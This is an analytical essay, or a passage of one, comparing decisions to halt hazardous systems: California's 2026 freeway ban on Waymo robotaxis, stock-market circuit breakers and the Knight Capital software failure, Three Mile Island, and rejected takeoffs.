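Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Problems started in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the fleet's awareness of closures.

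On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to SFist (2026), the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and came a day after Waymo suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and flooded roads. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, though news reports date the return to late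 July.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The patrol cars were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

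On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The department called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

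Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury in the freeway events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). By 30 November it had no permanent fix for the freeway problem and was keeping the cars off freeways.

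| Suspension | Trigger | Evidence in hand | Scope | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | A pedestrian's death | One crash and its video | Uber's testing in Arizona; Uber also stopped elsewhere | None stated |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A pedestrian dragged, and the DMV not told | The full video, plus earlier blockages and a collision | All driverless operation in California; Cruise soon stopped nationwide | Satisfy the DMV's requirements |
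| Waymo, May 2026 (its own decision) | Seven incursions in one day | 13 incursions in under six weeks | Freeway driving | Identify and address the root causes |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Three incursions and the traffic break | New incursions after a recall meant to prevent them | Driverless freeway driving in California; Waymo extended it to its other markets | Show that the cars safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles |

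### Did the DMV respond to the video?

There is a reasonable case that publicity influenced these decisions. Both of Waymo's freeway shutdowns came around the time of a widely shared clip. The six incursions in Phoenix led only to temporary restrictions, while the seven in the Bay Area, one of which was heavily covered in the media, led to a long pause and a recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, a critique from June, the safety engineer Koopman points out that Waymo issued recalls for flooded roads, school buses and construction zones only after high-profile news stories about each, but concedes that this is only a correlation. In the autumn, about five incidents led to no public restriction, assuming the eight up to 6 November include the three Burlingame cars.

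Waymo estimates that over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. These are the company's own comparisons, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, also finds fewer crashes, using its own method of deciding which crashes to count. Given this record, a regulator who grounds the cars when nobody has been hurt might seem to be reacting to a frightening video.

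But hazard explains the details of the order better than salience does. The DMV's formal finding rests on the construction zones, which the clip doesn't show. According to a department spokesperson in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the traffic break also contributed to the order. It was relevant evidence, because a car that tries to pass a police roadblock has failed at a task similar to respecting a closure. Potter reports that the clip spread widely before the order became public on 17 November, but it is unclear how many people had seen it when the DMV acted on the 11th.

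Publicity alone had not previously been enough to make the California DMV act. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, recalls the robotaxis that stopped at intersections during a San Francisco power cut and the driverless car that killed a much-loved cat called KitKat. By June 2026 the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The small number of actions is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of that time the department could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, which may have made it less willing to act.

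The second November recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November and kept its cars driving through intersections. The DMV stopped freeway driving, where the problem had caused no collision but had no working fix. Someone who reacted mainly to bad outcomes would probably have stopped the cars from driving through intersections and let them stay on freeways.

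The strongest evidence of a real hazard is that the incursions continued after Waymo's June update, which was meant to fix them. There were 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the fleet had grown, the amount of freeway driving is unknown, and both periods begin and end with an incident. Still, they give little sign that the update solved the problem.

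Koopman had already argued that Waymo's quick fixes kept failing and that there was little reason to trust the next one. Federal investigators are looking into a similar case, in which Waymos kept passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company deployed its fix. Each failed fix should lower a regulator's confidence in Waymo's next assurance, whether or not anyone filmed the failure.

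The 82% figure can't offset much of this. Waymo's safety page has described it as a comparison with human benchmarks for surface streets. Even if the newest figure included freeways, construction zones would barely affect it. If one mile in a thousand ran through a freeway construction zone, and Waymo's crash rate there was ten times the average human rate, its overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%, but the danger to people working in those zones would be severe.

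### Why crash counts cannot settle it quickly

Serious crashes are so rare that Waymo would need a clean record over a very long time to answer the DMV with convincing evidence that its cars rarely hurt anyone on freeways.

Suppose that deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for r:

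e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / N ≈ 3/N.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a fleet has driven N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/N deaths per mile.

US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. A fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death for the upper bound on its death rate to fall to that level. That would show only that the fleet was probably no worse than average. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

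Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, but most of its service area is ordinary streets. It breaks its mileage down by city but doesn't appear to have published a freeway total. Waymo says it was driving over 4 million miles a week earlier this year. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, which is purely an assumption, it was driving over 400,000 freeway miles a week.

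| Freeway miles without a death | 95% upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the US average | Time needed at 400,000 miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 250 times | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 million | 30 | 25 times | 25 weeks |
| 100 million | 3 | 2.5 times | 4.8 years |
| 250 million | 1.2 | equal | 12 years |

On this assumption, Waymo drove at most about 7.6 million freeway miles between the restart on 25 June and the Burlingame incursions. Even if no one died over that distance, Waymo's underlying death rate could still be 33 times the national average. Freeways are also safer per mile than the average road, so a fair comparison would require even more miles.

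Software updates make the problem worse. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and warns that Waymo's cars and software keep changing. Miles driven before the June update are weak evidence about the cars after it, and the strictest analysis would reset N to zero with every major release.

Injury crashes are much more common, so they provide evidence faster. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, mostly on city streets, and fewer than 1 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But the DMV is concerned about construction zones. If they make up one freeway mile in a thousand, robotaxis would have to drive nearly 800 million freeway miles to cover that distance inside them.

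Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles before the fatal crash in Tempe. At the average US death rate per mile, the chance of at least one death over that distance is about 3.5%, so a single death was real evidence that the programme was more dangerous than ordinary driving. The death is less surprising than 3.5% suggests, however, because people would have singled out whichever company had the first fatal crash.

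The same calculation shows that the absence of injuries in Waymo's incursions proves little. None of the 11 autumn events led to a collision. The 3/N shortcut is slightly inaccurate for so few events, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 24% on the chance of a collision per incursion. Even this bound is too low, because it treats the events as independent, and several cars that enter the same closure within a short time are closer to one event than to several.

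Incursions themselves are frequent enough to count. If Waymo wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, they would have to pass about 3,000 in a row without entering one. It could include staged closures and drives with a specialist behind the wheel, and nobody would have to wait for a worker to get hurt. (If the company checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good, it needs a sequential test, which a later section explains.)

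### Restricting part of a service

Before April 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to let a company keep operating or to suspend or revoke its permit. The new rules let it restrict just the part of the service causing the problem. The California DMV lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The State Assembly's paper adds limits on road type and hours of operation, and a requirement to put a test driver or support staff in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The Waymo order, which applied only to freeways, seems to be one of the first uses of this power.

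Under the threshold rule from the first section, a less disruptive stop is justified at a lower probability of harm. If the threshold for a full suspension is 1%, and a partial restriction prevents the same harm with a tenth of the disruption, the threshold for the restriction is about 0.1%. A regulator that can only order a full suspension may therefore be right to leave a moderate hazard alone, as the DMV perhaps was with Cruise in August 2023.

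Suspending Waymo's entire fleet could have led to about 12 more injury crashes a week, if the company's safety estimate is right and human drivers replaced all of its miles. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is about three fewer per million miles, and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. The freeway order avoids most of this harm, but it could still reduce safety somewhat if riders switch to driving themselves. MyNewsLA notes that some riders may also face longer trips.

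The narrower order also preserves some of the feedback that a stop usually eliminates. Waymo can keep testing on California freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can learn how its software handles closures while someone is there to intervene. But because a narrower order is less disruptive, it is also easier to issue for a bad reason. An official under pressure over a viral clip might restrict a service that they would never have shut down.

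Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This requirement matches the hazard much better than Arizona's open-ended order against Uber did. However, the publicly reported conditions include no maximum incursion rate, minimum number of closures or deadline, so the department will have to judge when the evidence is good enough.

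## Trading halts and the failure to stop Knight Capital's software

California's order against Waymo left officials to judge when the cars were safe enough to return to freeways. Most halts on US stock exchanges instead follow numerical rules written in advance, so trading stops whether or not anyone feels alarmed.

A written rule can still depend on a salient cue. Large price moves, the most visible sign of trouble in a market, trigger most trading halts. But prices can fall sharply for good reasons, such as a pandemic, and the hazard is often something harder to see, such as faulty software or a loss of liquidity (the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much).

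### Market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The first ones followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. From 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow (about 12% at the time) stopped trading for one hour and a 400-point fall (about 19%) stopped it for two, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advisers from trading firms.

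As the market rose, a fall of the same number of points became a smaller percentage loss. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October the first breaker tripped after a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow dropped another 200 points, and the second breaker closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found little evidence of the liquidity problems that would have justified a halt.

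In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the triggers at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to cause a market-wide halt in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that trigger didn't apply after 2:30 pm.

The exchanges then chose levels in between. The SEC approved the present rules as a pilot in 2012 and made them permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). They work as follows:

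1. Each morning, a computer system calculates the levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.
2. From 9:30 am, the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with those levels.
3. If the index falls 7% before 3:25 pm, all US stock and stock-option exchanges halt for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt. Each of these halts can happen only once a day.
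4. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day.
5. After a 15-minute halt, each stock's main exchange reopens it with an auction.

People still carry out part of this process. CME Group, the Chicago company that runs the main market for stock-index futures, doesn't receive the automatic signal. During the halts of March 2020, its staff heard the announcement on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later.

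Over three decades, the first trigger fell from 12% to about 5%, rose to 10%, and then fell to 7%. The exchanges adjusted the threshold, as the operator in the first section might have done, but kept much the same cue.

### Price bands for single stocks

The flash crash also led to halts for individual stocks. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the first version began as a pilot in June 2010, and in 2012 the SEC approved its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down. This system prevents trades outside a moving band of prices.

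*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), an SEC staff study, describes how the bands worked at the time. Each band is centred on a reference price, which starts at the day's opening price. The reference price moves to the stock's average price over the past five minutes whenever that average is at least 1% away from it. The band extended 5% either side of the reference price for large stocks and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. These widths doubled in the first 15 minutes and last 25 minutes of the day, although the exchanges have since dropped the extra width for some securities.

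Suppose a large stock has a reference price of $100, so it can trade between $95 and $105. Heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $95. If buyers take those shares within 15 seconds, trading continues. If the asking price stays at $95 for longer, trading in the stock pauses everywhere for at least five minutes. The 15-second wait makes the rule partly a test of liquidity, because a brief dip ends without a pause when there are enough buyers.

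On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy caused a worldwide sell-off that severely tested the bands. Trading paused in 302 of the 1,569 US exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose shares trade like stocks. WisdomTree, a company that sells ETFs, reports in *ETFs* (2016) that there were more than 1,200 halts across all listed securities that morning. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that ETFs accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

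Gerig and Murphy compared each fund's trading that morning with its trading on the previous four Mondays. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The funds that had lost the most liquidity were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the least. So pauses were more likely at funds with a real problem. A fund's size and its liquidity on ordinary Mondays didn't consistently predict a pause, so a list of fragile funds drawn up beforehand from those measures would have been of little use.

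It is less clear whether the pauses helped. WisdomTree points out that rising prices triggered halts during the recovery, just as falling prices had. Some funds were trading far below the value of their assets, and if such a fund hit its upper band while recovering, the pause kept the wrong price in place for longer. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that a preliminary SEC study attributed the turbulence partly to trading rules and opening procedures.

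### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stocks, and set the first threshold at 5%. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days and the authorities quickly abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts, on 4 and 7 January, failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and contributed to speculation and volatility.

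Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that the threshold for halting trading should reflect how much prices normally move. Chinese stocks swing more than American ones, so a 5% fall in China is weaker evidence that something has gone wrong than the same fall in the United States. China nevertheless chose a lower threshold than the American 7%, which made needless halts likely.

The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The table shows each fall from the previous day's close.

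| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices became steadier afterwards. In its report's conclusions, the Working Group wrote that the volatility of these prices fell close to its level in January, before the crisis. In the detailed analysis, however, it reported this only for ETFs and found that volatility more generally settled at the level of the surrounding weeks, which were highly volatile.

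The larger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Prices tend to be most volatile just after the opening, so they would probably have steadied anyway on three of the four days. The exchanges and trading firms in the group also run or use the system they were judging.

Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that right after reopening, stocks were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped on balance. Chen, however, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold and thinks the market would probably have been fine without halts. If he is right, all four halts were unnecessary, though each lasted only 15 minutes.

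### Does a threshold attract the price?

Unlike a car being tested, traders know what triggers a halt and can act before it happens. If they rush to sell as the price nears the threshold, the halt rule helps cause the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market and compared it with and without a breaker. The effect arises in steps:

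1. During a halt, investors can't sell, whatever news arrives. Holding shares is therefore riskier if a halt is likely.
2. As the market falls towards the threshold, some investors sell to avoid being stuck.
3. Other investors will face the same risk, so they buy only at a lower price.
4. The lower price brings the threshold closer, which makes a halt more likely and gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

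The model predicts that prices become more volatile near the threshold and that the chance of a halt rises faster and faster. Neither effect requires panic, because an investor who must raise cash by the afternoon has a sensible reason to sell before trading stops, even if everyone would be better off waiting.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues used trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, a futures contract on CME that follows the S&P 500. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. These results fit the model but are not conclusive, because a market close to the threshold has also just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to be turbulent with or without a breaker.

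Some other evidence supports the effect. According to the Working Group's own history, the prospect of closing for the day may have added to the selling after the first halt in October 1997. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited evidence from China that selling intensified near the 7% threshold there, and recommended raising the American trigger to 10%. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their maximum permitted price during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of that maximum grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold.

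The Working Group rejects the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% thresholds. It notes that on 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell no more than 6.07%. On the four halt days the index kept falling after trading resumed but never reached 13%, so neither threshold seemed to determine where prices settled. This argument is fairly weak, because the magnet effect concerns how prices approach a threshold. An index can fall faster as it nears the 7% threshold and then continue to 9%.

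March 2020 also offers little to observe. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after just a second. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before each of these three. The index approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March.

A better objection comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, which examined high-frequency data from the same month. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, when the magnet effect should have been strongest. Although the federation represents exchanges, it did test the effect directly. The effect seems likely to exist in some markets, particularly where the threshold is tight compared with normal price swings, but its size in the United States is still uncertain.

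Changing the trigger might reduce the effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by a given level of volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by a price. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

### The five-second pause on 6 May 2010

One safeguard in the flash crash was already closer to this idea. At 2:32 pm that day, a mutual fund group began using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official investigation, which found that the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The program therefore tried to sell faster as trading volume rose.

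The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 pm, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

With so few buyers, the immediate danger came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One stop order can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Terrence Duffy, then CME Group's executive chairman, told a US Senate subcommittee how this happened (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

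- Ordinary selling took the E-mini from just under 1,070 points to 1,062.
- At 1,062, a stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price to 1,060.25, which set off more stop orders and took it to 1,059.
- At 1,059, another stop order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,056, where still more were waiting.

CME's software checks whether triggered stop orders would trade beyond a set distance, which for the E-mini was six points, or about half a percent. The fall from 1,062 to 1,056 reached that limit, and the software stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still cancel or change orders and enter new ones, except orders to trade at any available price.

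The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. It gained 6.4% in the 23 minutes after the low, and the market-wide circuit breaker never tripped.

The software's trigger is still based on price, but it measures how far a chain of stop orders would push the price down when buyers are scarce. This is much closer to the hazard than the total fall since the previous day. The pause was also so short that, by the threshold rule in the first section, even a small chance of a cascade would justify it.

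The evidence that the pause worked is one episode, described by the exchange that designed it. Prices might have recovered anyway, although the timing suggests the pause helped, since a 13-minute slide ended at that exact moment. Kirilenko and colleagues, all four of whom had worked for the futures regulator as employees or contractors, also recommend wider use of short pauses. In a seminar abstract on circuit breakers in the same futures, however, Winkelmann (2025) finds that they delay the move to a new price and that prices then systematically overshoot.

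The pause also covered only one part of a connected market. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual stocks, but Duffy says orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no similar protection. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54 pm, more than two minutes after the futures turned upwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Today's price bands avoid this problem by pausing a stock on every exchange at once.

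### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

None of these rules dealt directly with a malfunction inside a single trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the staff of Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks, had to deal with one themselves. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

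Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

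In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

Knight's systems recorded the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system emailed a group of staff about orders placed for pre-market trading. The emails named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30 am. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

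The emails are an example of a silent hazard. They contained the name of the faulty function almost an hour and a half before it did any damage, but nothing about them stood out, and the word "disabled" may even sound reassuring. Their importance is obvious in hindsight, but the SEC doesn't say how many similar messages the staff received on ordinary days, so it is hard to know how difficult these would have been to spot. Turning every error message into an alarm wouldn't necessarily help, which is why aircraft suppress some warnings at critical moments, as the next section explains.

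When the market opened, the eighth server began to process orders with the old code. The code had no working count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of stocks it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the software ran.

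A market-wide circuit breaker would have been of little use, because Knight's purchases and sales nearly cancelled out across the market. But they did harm individual stocks, including 37 in which Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%.

Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits or generate alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

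The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and the runaway orders increased.

The attempt made sense if the team believed the new code was at fault, which was a natural suspicion on its first day. But the staff could have disconnected the router before investigating the cause, though this would have interrupted customers' orders. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

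The order doesn't describe what anyone thought or felt, or whether anyone proposed disconnecting SMARS earlier, so it can't show that emotion delayed the stop. It does show that a striking symptom isn't enough to make people stop a system promptly, at least when they have no agreed criterion for stopping and are busy looking for the cause.

### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted the market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and firms had to begin complying in July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and requires them to have controls reasonably designed to:

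- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- ensure that trading complies with other regulations.

Firms must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

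The first two requirements move the decision from a person watching a screen to software that acts before an order leaves the firm. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the firm had connected the account's $2 million limit to its order system, the limit could have stopped SMARS almost immediately. Such a low limit might have blocked some legitimate trading, but Knight already accepted that trade-off in one of its trading groups, which had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

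Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also missed this gap after an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

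Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

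## Reactor operators and airline pilots under alarm

Knight's technicians increased the firm's losses by removing working code. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake on 28 March 1979, when they cut back an emergency cooling system that had started automatically and was working properly. Some airline pilots have likewise turned a survivable fault into an accident by trying to stop too late in a takeoff.

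In both settings, stopping can itself cause harm. The threshold rule in the first section was based on the assumption that stopping prevents harm and that a needless stop has only minor consequences. Let q be the probability that stopping causes harm, and M the size of that harm. Ignoring smaller losses, stopping is the better choice only when p × L > q × M. The operator or pilot therefore has to judge both p and q, but an alarm usually gives information about only one of them.

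### The accident at Three Mile Island

The reactor's cooling water was at 500 to 600°F and stayed liquid only because it was under high pressure. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water and steam, kept the pressure steady. John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential inquiry, explained in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) that operators learned to watch the water level in this tank. If the level was high enough, they assumed the system had enough water. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no instrument showed whether water covered the core.

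The accident at Three Mile Island began 36 seconds after 4 am, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

| Time since the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | A relief valve on the pressurizer has opened to release pressure, and the reactor shuts itself down |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open; a light shows only that its power is off, so operators assume it has shut |
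| 48 seconds | The pressurizer level starts to rise while the pressure keeps falling |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4½ minutes | An operator shuts down one pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil; operators start to drain more water from the system |
| 10 minutes | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building |
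| 1 h 13 min to 1 h 40 min | Operators turn off all four main coolant pumps, which are shaking violently |
| 2 h 22 min | Operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |
| 2 h 47 min | As much as two-thirds of the core is out of the water |

The water level in the pressurizer rose at first because pumps were adding water faster than the leak removed it and the remaining water was heating up and expanding. Once the water boiled, steam in the reactor pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the high reading was by then partly a result of the leak.

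The operators had learned to fear the opposite problem, a system completely full of water, which they call "going solid". Without a cushion of steam, the pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may break. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the injection, told the commission that the rapid rise in the water level had made him think the injection was excessive.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Another operator, Craig Faust, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Two closed valves also kept backup water from the steam generators for eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew.

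Parts of the core may have reached 4,000°F. The President's Commission found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency injection alone.

### Fixation or bad training

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* says that the operators "fixated" on the high water level and discounted many signs of a leak. The pipe leading from the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. Water was collecting in the containment building, where temperature and pressure were also rising. Nobody connected these signs for more than two hours.

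Others think the operators reasoned properly from what they had been taught. The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the crew made errors only after the plant had gone beyond what engineers then understood about such reactors. BTW Media points out that the crew had done better than the national average in licensing. It also describes a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, a plant from the same manufacturer. The relief valve stuck open, pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators interrupted the emergency injection, but they closed the backup valve in time to prevent damage.

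Davis-Besse is the best evidence on this question. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake in response to the same readings, the likely cause is something they shared, such as their training or instruments. The operators relied on the level gauge because their training had made it important to them, even though many of the hundred alarms going off were more striking.

Training is a weaker explanation for the two hours that followed. The commission held that falling pressure and a constant coolant temperature should have clearly alerted the operators to a leak, although it also blamed their training for their failure to recognize it. The crew did have an innocent explanation for the high temperature in the pipe from the relief valve. The pipe normally ran at about 198°F because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher temperature to heat left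 over from when the relief valve had opened.

The decision to turn off the main coolant pumps fits the salience explanation better. The violent shaking came from steam passing through the pumps, so it was good evidence of a hazard. But the operators feared that it would damage the pumps or the pipes, and they stopped the forced flow of water through the core. Even here, they were following their training.

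### Stopping a takeoff after V1

Before each takeoff, an airline crew gets a speed called V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. *Takeoff Safety*, a pilot guide that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, produced with the industry, defines V1 as the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which an aircraft whose engine has just failed can continue the takeoff and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

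Raising V1 increases the weight at which an aircraft can still take off after an engine fails, because it has more speed when it loses the thrust. It also reduces the weight at which the aircraft can stop, because less runway is left. The maximum weight for a given runway occurs at the V1 where these two limits are equal.

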